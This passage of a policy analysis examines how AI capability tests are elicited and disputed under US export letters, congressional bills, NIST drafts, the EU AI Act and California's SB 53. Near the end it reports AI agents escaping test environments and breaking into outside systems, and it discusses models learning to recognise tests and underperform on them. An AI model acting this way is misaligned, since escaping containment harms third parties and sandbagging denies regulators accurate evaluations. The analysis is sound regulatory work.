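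On 26 June Commerce exempted certain trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but its letter did not mention Fable 5. Anthropic got both models back on 1 July. By then a customer with employees in Canada had sued, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its powers. Mayer Brown notes that the government had never before treated a model itself as controlled technology, and that Commerce had long advised that remote access to cloud software was not an export. The firm suggests that Commerce could later publish a formal control with technical parameters, which would show developers what level of capability worries the government.

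### Licensing in practice

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on the day of the second letter, only to a small group of partners. The company said it had shown the government what the models could do and that officials had asked for the limited launch. On 8 July the administration approved a broad release. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, also by Conner, argues that these events in effect turned the voluntary framework into a licensing system, because every developer had seen what happened to Anthropic.

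The argument describes the incentives persuasively, but the administration may not treat every model this way. The Center accepts that a government may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, and Anthropic agrees, provided that there is a fair statutory process "grounded in technical facts". However, a developer cannot tell what it would have to change about a model for it to pass. The administration has published no threshold that explains why GPT-5.6 had to wait on 26 June and could go ahead 12 days later, when the model was presumably much the same. Officials may have finished their tests, or OpenAI may have improved its safeguards. These explanations would imply quite different meanings of "capability".

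### Two bills in Congress

Senator Mark Warner's bill, the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026*, would cover models based on capability alone. It defines a frontier model as one that "exhibits or could be modified to exhibit" high performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health. The wording resembles that of President Biden's 2023 order, but it drops the order's qualifier "easily" before "modified."

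Without "easily", the definition comes close to the best-effort reading. The bill sets no minimum company size or compute threshold, and no limit on the cost of the modification. A small company could offer a weak model and still be covered if a well-funded team could train it to hack well. Fine-tuning has limits, and OpenAI's attempt to make gpt-oss better at hacking barely raised its scores. But a provider would need to try the modification, or have good evidence from someone else's attempt, to rule this out.

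The bill would create an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board inside NIST to work out how to test for "high levels of performance" and to reassess the tests periodically. This is a sensible way to keep elicitation conditions up to date. However, the bill gives the Board no deadline for this work. Providers' main duty is to give the NSA access to the model, including its weights, at least 21 days before release, and this applies even if the Board hasn't finished. A provider could therefore owe access before anyone had decided which capabilities counted. Providers that fail to give access have seven days to comply before facing fines that start at $100,000 a day.

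With access to the weights, the NSA could fine-tune a model and run it without safeguards, and so test it far more thoroughly than outside evaluators usually can. The bill would not let the government block a release based on its findings. King & Spalding notes that providers would have to give access but would not need approval or have to adopt any protections.

The other bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), follows the state laws. Representative Jay Obernolte introduced it in July, and it covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The largest developers of these models must assess whether each model has "a capability that could pose a catastrophic risk", which is nearly the same wording as in SB 53. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records that the House referred the bill to two committees.

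The FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk differs from SB 53's in two ways that would affect testing. SB 53 covers "expert-level assistance" with certain weapons, while the federal bill covers "assistance that is not publicly available", so testers would compare a model's answers with public sources instead of deciding whether an expert could have written them. The federal bill also adds cyber weapons to the list, so a model that helps a team of professional hackers build one could count. SB 53 probably doesn't cover a model that helps such a team, because humans supervise the attack. Under the federal bill, developers would therefore have to test the model both on its own and with skilled people.

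The bill would also give a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security the power that California's agencies lack. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to set minimum requirements for developers' frameworks, including requirements on how developers assess capabilities. Nothing in the bill would stop the Under Secretary from requiring a minimum number of attempts, or a budget that testers raise until scores level off. The largest developers would also need independent verifiers, who would have to submit their benchmarks and methods to get a licence. Verifiers could lose the licence if technology made those methods obsolete, which gives them a useful incentive to keep their methods current, since last year's token budget is often too small.

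According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the bill would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model only after finding in writing that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, except for provisional orders of up to 45 days. Every order would have to state its basis and the conditions for lifting it. By contrast, Commerce's June letter cited legal grounds but, by Anthropic's account, gave no specific details of the security concern. The summary mentions no standard for the tests behind a written finding, so even under the bill a finding could rest on one jailbreak demonstration. The bill's procedure would be the only way for federal officials to restrict a model on the grounds of imminent catastrophic risk, though Commerce might argue that its export controls rested on different grounds.

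The same bill would stop states from imposing new substantive duties on developers in this area, and the summary lists the California, New York and Illinois laws as the bill's targets. If Congress passed it, federal rules on elicitation would matter much more, because states could not easily make up for weak ones.

Other federal bills set their scope by measures other than capability. Biometric Update describes one that covers models based on training compute. Tom's Hardware describes another, the AI Kill Switch Act, that uses revenue and the cost of computing.

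### NIST's drafts and the institutes' practice

NIST has drafted two voluntary guides to testing. One of them, AI 800-1, covers managing the risk that people misuse powerful models. NIST began it under Biden's executive order and published a second draft in January 2025. The guide asks developers to identify the attackers they are worried about and what those attackers would try to do, and then to measure the risk. It therefore takes the misuser reading and, like the EU Code, lets the developer choose the attacker.

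Critics of NIST's first draft thought it put too much burden on a model's original developer and suited open models poorly. NIST responded by adding material on open models and on other companies in the supply chain. It also added an appendix on methods for evaluating capabilities, which is more relevant to elicitation than the other additions.

In January 2026, CAISI published a draft of AI 800-2, which covers how to choose and run automated benchmarks and how to analyse and report the results. It is the more useful guide for comparing models, and would have helped with a fault like DeepSeek-R1's unfinished answers. It does not cover human attackers working alongside a model, which automated benchmarks cannot measure.

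CAISI's tests show why safeguards need to be treated separately from capabilities. In its 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek's models, testers used a common jailbreak and counted how often each model complied with plainly malicious requests. DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94 percent of them, while the American comparison models complied with 8 percent. These rates measure how easily an attacker can reach a model's abilities, but not how dangerous those abilities are. The people arguing over Fable 5 needed both measurements.

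The UK's AISI cannot make developers follow its methods, but it has published more than most about how it tests, including its elicitation checklist and, in its cyber reports, the budgets and numbers of attempts it used. The table compares its practice with the American documents.

| | NIST AI 800-1 (2025 draft) | NIST AI 800-2 (2026 draft) | AISI's cyber ranges | US pre-release framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
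| Purpose | Managing misuse risk | Running and reporting automated benchmarks | Measuring attacks on simulated networks | Identifying and reviewing covered frontier models |
| Tools | No fixed set | No fixed set | Agent with access to the network | Not public |
| Token budget | No fixed figure | No fixed figure | 100 million per attempt on The Last Ones | Not public |
| Attempts | No fixed figure | No fixed figure | Ten on The Last Ones | Not public |
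| Legal force | Voluntary | Voluntary | None | Voluntary |

### How guidance could become binding

NIST was probably right not to set numerical test budgets, because its guides cover many kinds of test, and a budget that suits a hacking task would be absurd for a medical quiz. But without numbers, readers can't use the guides to decide whether three attempts at 10 million tokens were enough.

AI 800-2 can still acquire legal force. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they incorporate national and international standards, so a company might write in its framework that it follows AI 800-2. California's Attorney General could then enforce that commitment, and from 2028 an Illinois auditor could check whether the company kept it. The company would have trouble defending a score that it reported without the test conditions.

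This route has two weak points. First, SB 53 requires a company to describe its approach to standards but not to adopt any particular one, and the company could reasonably say that a NIST draft isn't yet a national standard. Second, a company that does adopt the guide would mostly be promising to plan its tests well and report them clearly, and it could fully keep that promise with a token budget too small to reveal a dangerous ability. An auditor could check more under Appendix 3.2 of the EU Code, which requires elicitation to match what relevant attackers could do.

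The FRONTIER Act offers a more direct path. Its new Under Secretary would be in the Commerce Department, as NIST is, and could copy parts of NIST's guides into binding rules. The bill's clause on outside practices tells developers to incorporate widely accepted methods "for risk mitigation", but a company could argue that elicitation measures a risk without mitigating it. The Under Secretary would do better to avoid that argument by putting elicitation in the minimum requirements for assessing capabilities.

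## Disputed results and proposals for settling them

Suppose a developer tests a new model on a simulated company network, allowing it 10 million tokens per attempt. The model fails all ten attempts, and the developer writes in its safety report that the model "cannot take over a company network". Three months after release, an outside tester allows the same model 100 million tokens per attempt, and it succeeds in three of ten.

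The counts alone don't prove that the budget made the difference. If the model had the same chance of success in all 20 attempts, there would be about a one in ten chance that all three successes fell among the tester's ten. The logs are better evidence, because if every successful run needed more than 30 million tokens, the developer's limit would have stopped all three. In that case, the developer reported its tests accurately but drew a conclusion that is false on the best-effort reading.

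If the developer is large and its model is above both the EU and the California compute thresholds, the AI Act's stricter duties and SB 53 both apply.

### The AI Office's powers

Articles 91, 92 and 93 of the AI Act set out the European Commission's relevant powers. Article 91 lets the Commission request a provider's test documentation and anything else it needs to assess compliance. In this dispute it would ask for the token budget, the scaffold, the number of attempts and the transcripts. The request must specify what the Commission wants and mention the fines for incomplete or misleading answers. A provider that was asked for its token budget and sent only its scores would risk a fine.

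Under Article 92, the AI Office can test the model itself on two grounds, after consulting a board of member states' representatives. It can test to check compliance if the provider's information is insufficient, or to investigate EU-wide risks from models already in the systemic-risk category. If the dispute were about whether the model belonged in that category, only the first ground would apply, so the Office would have to request information before it could test.

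*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how these evaluations work. The European Commission can demand access to the model's weights and to everything the provider's own employees can use. Providers must ensure that no technical or other constraint materially impedes an appropriate evaluation, as a cap of 10 million tokens surely would here. The Commission can set minimum speeds, which matter when one run takes 15 hours, and can make the provider stop logging what the testers do. But the regulation sets no token budget or number of attempts for the Commission's own tests, so a provider could still call those tests unrealistic.

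Article 93 lets the Commission request protective measures only if its own evaluation under Article 92 raises a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk, so the outside tester's three successes would not be enough. The Commission could appoint the tester as an independent expert and have it repeat the runs. Before doing so, it would have to consider the tester's contracts with AI companies over at least the previous 12 months. This could complicate the appointment, since experienced evaluators often work for those companies.

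Article 93 lets the Commission request measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which mainly concern documentation, copyright and legal representatives. It does not mention Article 55, which contains the duty to evaluate models, so the Commission has no express power under Article 93 to order better tests. The Commission can make a provider's voluntary commitments binding, but only commitments to "mitigation measures", which may not include better testing.

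### What the AI Office would have to show

Under *Article 101*, the European Commission can fine a provider only if it finds that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. A later tester's success with a larger budget does not prove either. The Commission would have to show that the original test fell below the state of the art when the provider ran it. The case for negligence would be strong if AISI had already published results showing that cyber performance keeps improving past 10 million tokens, but weak if the later tester had succeeded only with a scaffold invented after the model's release.

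The Commission can impose a fine up to five years after the conduct in question. Almost any test from 2026 will look crude in 2031, so officials would need evidence from 2026 of what competent testers knew then. The provider would have at least 21 days to respond to the preliminary findings, in no more than 50 pages plus annexes.

Supplying misleading information is a separate ground for a fine, and probably an easier one to prove, because officials could compare the provider's answer with the provider's logs without deciding what the state of the art was. An employee who knew of a longer, successful internal run could report it through the AI Office's whistleblower tool, which the European Commission describes in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

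The Commission does not have to prove fault to request protective measures, so it could address the danger before resolving any dispute about the provider's conduct. In urgent cases it can also order interim measures, such as keeping the model off the market, but only after a preliminary finding that the provider broke the Act. A provider that tested well and still missed the capability might not have broken the Act, and the Commission would then have to use the slower request procedure.

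### False statements under SB 53

SB 53 bars frontier developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk, but it does not give California the power to test models (enacted text in AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53*, 2025). Large developers also may not make such statements about their compliance with their own frameworks. The law exempts statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable at the time, so an honest belief based on a careless test would not be protected.

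The Attorney General would first have to show that the statement "cannot take over a company network" was about catastrophic risk. The developer could reply that taking over one company's network rarely causes $1 billion in damage, but that would be unconvincing if the statement came from the developer's summary of its catastrophic risk assessments.

The parties would next dispute whether the sentence was false. The developer might claim that "cannot" described the product as sold, with its safeguards on, while the tester had removed them. SB 53 does not specify which reading of a capability claim a court should use. A court would probably ask what readers of the report would have understood, and an unqualified "cannot" suggests more than "did not in our ten attempts".

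If the statement was false, the case would depend on whether it was reasonable. Published evidence about larger budgets would count against the developer, and an unreported successful internal run would count against it much more.

The developer could have avoided most of this by writing "no successes in ten attempts of 10 million tokens each", which the tester's result does not contradict. SB 53 therefore gives companies a reason to publish their elicitation conditions, even though it doesn't require them to. But it also gives them a reason to write statements such as "we consider the risk acceptable", which are even harder to disprove.

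SB 53 does not expressly require a developer to correct a statement that was reasonable when made. But if the developer repeated the claim after the tester's result, that would be a new statement, and it would be hard to defend as made in good faith. The penalty clause covers only large developers, so a smaller frontier developer that made the same false statement seems to face no civil penalty under it.

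### When a regulator's score prevails

Suppose a provider and a regulator dispute a benchmark score that decides whether the AI Act's stricter duties apply. Under the rule Hobbhahn and colleagues proposed, the regulator's better score prevails only if the regulator used the methods the provider claimed. A regulator that used ten times as many tokens did not use the same methods, so the provider's low score would stand.

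This only works for a provider that reported its token limit. If the provider had reported only its tools and number of attempts, the regulator could say that its own longer runs fit the same description. The rule would protect a provider that disclosed a weak test, but not one that left out its token limit. This would encourage disclosure, and comparing models at equal token budgets is fair when deciding whether a law covers a model. But applying the rule to a risk assessment would be dangerous, because a known capability could be counted as absent.

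### Enforcement so far

The Commission has had these powers since 2 August 2026. According to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, the AI Office had relied mainly on technical discussions with companies until then and planned to use formal powers when discussions were not enough.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told Euractiv that the requests covered security, the access developers give outside evaluators, how developers act on outside safety recommendations and how they monitor released models (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques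 de sécurité*). Evaluators' access affects how well they can elicit a model's capabilities, but she did not mention token budgets or any other test conditions.

The Commission has also asked OpenAI and Anthropic about break-ins by their models. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), summarising a Euronews report, says that an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, while an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The AI Office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) reports that a Commission spokesman had warned in September that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall models in extreme cases.

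No public case has yet depended on how a model's capabilities were elicited. The break-ins themselves showed that the models could get into outside systems, so no test was needed. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presents the legal question as whether the AI Act covers a model that escapes from a test environment. The American dispute over Fable 5 came closer, since the two sides disagreed about what a jailbreak had demonstrated, but the Commerce Department's letter contained no capability finding to contest.

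The AI Office is preparing for harder cases. In October it published a workshop report on a proposed system for scoring outside evaluators' qualifications and independence (European Commission, *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*). In January 2027 it will hold a workshop on "embedded evaluations", in which independent evaluators get employee-like access to a company's models, staff and documents for an extended period. The European Commission's *Call for participants* asks how evaluators could expand an assessment's scope while it is under way, how to resolve disputes over such changes, and whether evaluators may publicly disclose their methods and any access they were refused. An evaluator would need answers to these questions before raising a test's token budget from 10 million to 100 million.

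### Fixed protocols and open standards

A fixed public protocol would have prevented the dispute in the example. If the rules had required everyone to run ten attempts of 100 million tokens each, the developer would have known how to test its model, and an official could have checked the logs in an afternoon. Two developers with equally able models would also have got roughly the same result. The main objection is that a protocol goes out of date quickly and developers can tune their models to it. A protocol can also be wrong for a new kind of model from the start, as DeepSeek-R1's unfinished answers showed.

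An open standard, such as the "state of the art" in Article 55 of the AI Act and Appendix 3.2 of the EU Code, improves as testers learn more, so a developer can't rely on a budget that researchers have already shown to be too small. But it also can't be sure in advance that it has done enough, and a regulator will usually judge its test after somebody has found a better one.

The choice between a fixed protocol and an open standard should depend on what the test is for. An open standard suits risk assessment, while a fixed protocol suits decisions about coverage because officials can revise it for the next round. A regulator could also combine the two by setting a minimum protocol and requiring developers to raise the budget until the score levels off.

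With that combination, testers would have to count partial progress, such as how many of the attack's steps the model completed. In the example, the developer's score had already "levelled off" because it was zero at every budget up to 10 million tokens. But a model that reached step 5 with 2 million tokens and step 14 with 10 million was still improving.

### Named attackers

A regulator could keep an open standard and still tell testers when they can stop by naming the attacker they must imitate. The test would then measure a specific danger, and testers could stop once they had spent as much as that attacker could. At the price of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs on Zero Energy, 100 million tokens would cost about $230. A criminal with $2,500 could pay for all ten of the outside tester's attempts, so the developer's smaller budget would plainly have been inadequate for imitating that attacker.

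If the regulator fixed the attacker's budget in dollars, the test would also get stricter as prices fell, without anyone having to amend the protocol. At the median prices on Zero Energy, $1,000 would pay for two runs with GPT-6 Astra and five with the newer GPT-6.2 Astra.

The objection is that somebody has to choose the attacker, and a modest change in the attacker's budget can reverse the finding. Letting the regulator choose would at least stop providers from each picking a convenient attacker. But if the regulator names a criminal, a developer that tests only for that attacker may learn nothing about what a government's hackers could do with the same model.

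### Disclosure and safety margins

Mandatory disclosure of test conditions is the least burdensome proposal. In the example, readers would have seen the 10-million-token limit on the day of release, and anyone who knew AISI's results could have objected then instead of three months later. Disclosure leaves developers free to change their methods, and it would help a regulator use any of the other proposals. But it doesn't fix a bad test, and few customers or legislators know whether 10 million tokens is a lot.

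Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, proposes more structured disclosure. The AI Office would maintain a public taxonomy of the points in a model's life at which developers have to make judgement calls, such as deciding what counts as a conclusive evaluation or when to stop testing. Providers would report each decision and the principles behind it. They could still decide as they liked, but the Office could compare their choices, identify outliers and challenge them.

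A model's score on a capability test can depend heavily on how the testers count refusals. In one of Martino Lena's examples, OpenAI counted a refusal by GPT-6 Astra as a success, on the assumption that the model could have done the task. Suppose a model solves 30 of 100 tasks, fails 30 and refuses 40. It scores 70 percent by OpenAI's method, 30 percent if refusals count as failures, and 50 percent if the testers leave refusals out. OpenAI's choice is the cautious one, and Martino Lena calls it defensible, but a reader who compared OpenAI's score with another company's could easily be misled.

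The taxonomy would make such differences visible, and officials could start building it from documents companies have already published. But a provider could fill in every entry with bland statements such as "we stopped when further testing was no longer informative", so the Office would need to ask for numbers wherever they exist. The proposal also sets no standard, by design, so the developer in the example could have fully explained its 10-million-token limit and still missed the capability.

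Safety margins address that problem by assuming that every test misses something. A margin on the score is sensible when tests understate scores by a fairly steady amount, but the amount varies a great deal. In the example, the score rose from zero to 30 percent, so a margin of 10 percentage points would not have helped. Putting the margin on the test budget may work better, for instance by requiring no successes at ten times what the relevant attacker could spend. However, the right multiple is still a guess, and testing at a larger budget costs more.

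### Testing by the regulator

A regulator that runs its own tests gains nothing from a low score and can treat every developer the same. In the example, the AI Office could have run the longer attempts itself before or soon after release. It could also test a random selection of models, which would give every developer a reason to test properly.

The main objection to official testing is regulators' limited capacity. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began. They would have to follow several fast-moving companies across biology, cybersecurity and loss of control. Outside experts and embedded evaluators can help, but they come from a small pool, and strict independence rules make it smaller. Regulators, like developers, can also under-elicit a model's capabilities. An official test that missed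 a capability for lack of a good scaffold might do more harm than a developer's test with the same flaw, because people would trust it more.

### What happened with vehicle emissions

Carmakers and regulators have had a similar argument. From the 1990s until 2017, European laboratories tested new cars on rollers, running each one through the same pattern of speeds for about 20 minutes. Buyers could compare any two cars, and governments could base taxes on the results.

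Carmakers learned to do well on the test, often by legal means such as preparing the test cars to roll more easily than the ones customers bought. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, estimated that new cars' carbon dioxide emissions on the road exceeded the official figures by less than 10 percent in 2001 and by around 40 percent in 2015.

Volkswagen went further and cheated, using software that detected a laboratory test and turned the emission controls fully on only during the test. In 2014 researchers at West Virginia University drove diesel cars with portable measuring equipment and found that a Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. The company admitted the following year that about 11 million cars had the software.

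From 2017 the EU required new car models to pass a test on real roads as well as a more demanding laboratory test. Traffic and weather vary between road tests, but the rules set limits on the route, temperature and altitude. They also let cars exceed the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides on the road, at first emitting up to 2.1 times the limit and later up to 1.43 times.

AI regulators could copy this arrangement. A fixed protocol would produce comparable scores, and a second test with varied tools and larger token budgets would show whether those scores hold under other conditions. Choosing a small token budget resembles the carmakers' legal preparations, while training a model to fail the official questions would be roughly what Volkswagen did. Carmakers and AI developers both benefit from low results, so regulators have good reason to check them outside the official test.

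### Where the comparison fails

Air pollution is the sum of millions of trips, so emissions rules address ordinary driving, which a road test can sample directly. The AI laws address rare events, where one successful attack may be enough to cause serious harm. Watching how customers normally use a model would reveal little about what a determined criminal could get from it, and nobody can run the equivalent of a road test for a biological weapon.

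Cars also change slowly. The old European test cycle lasted for more than two decades and grew less accurate, but new software from a third party did not increase a car's emissions tenfold within months of its test. Such software can sharply raise a model's measured abilities without any change to its weights.

Volkswagen's engineers wrote software to cheat emissions tests, so regulators could ban it and punish the company. But a model might learn in training to recognise tests and do worse on them without anyone at the developer intending it. Penalties for dishonest developers would not prevent this, and a second test would expose it only if the model did not recognise that it was being tested.

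Engineers can measure the error of a portable emissions sensor and set an allowance for it, such as the 1.43 factor in vehicle emissions rules. Regulators cannot calculate an equivalent allowance for AI tests, because testers discover how much under-elicitation lowered a model's scores only when somebody finds a better method.
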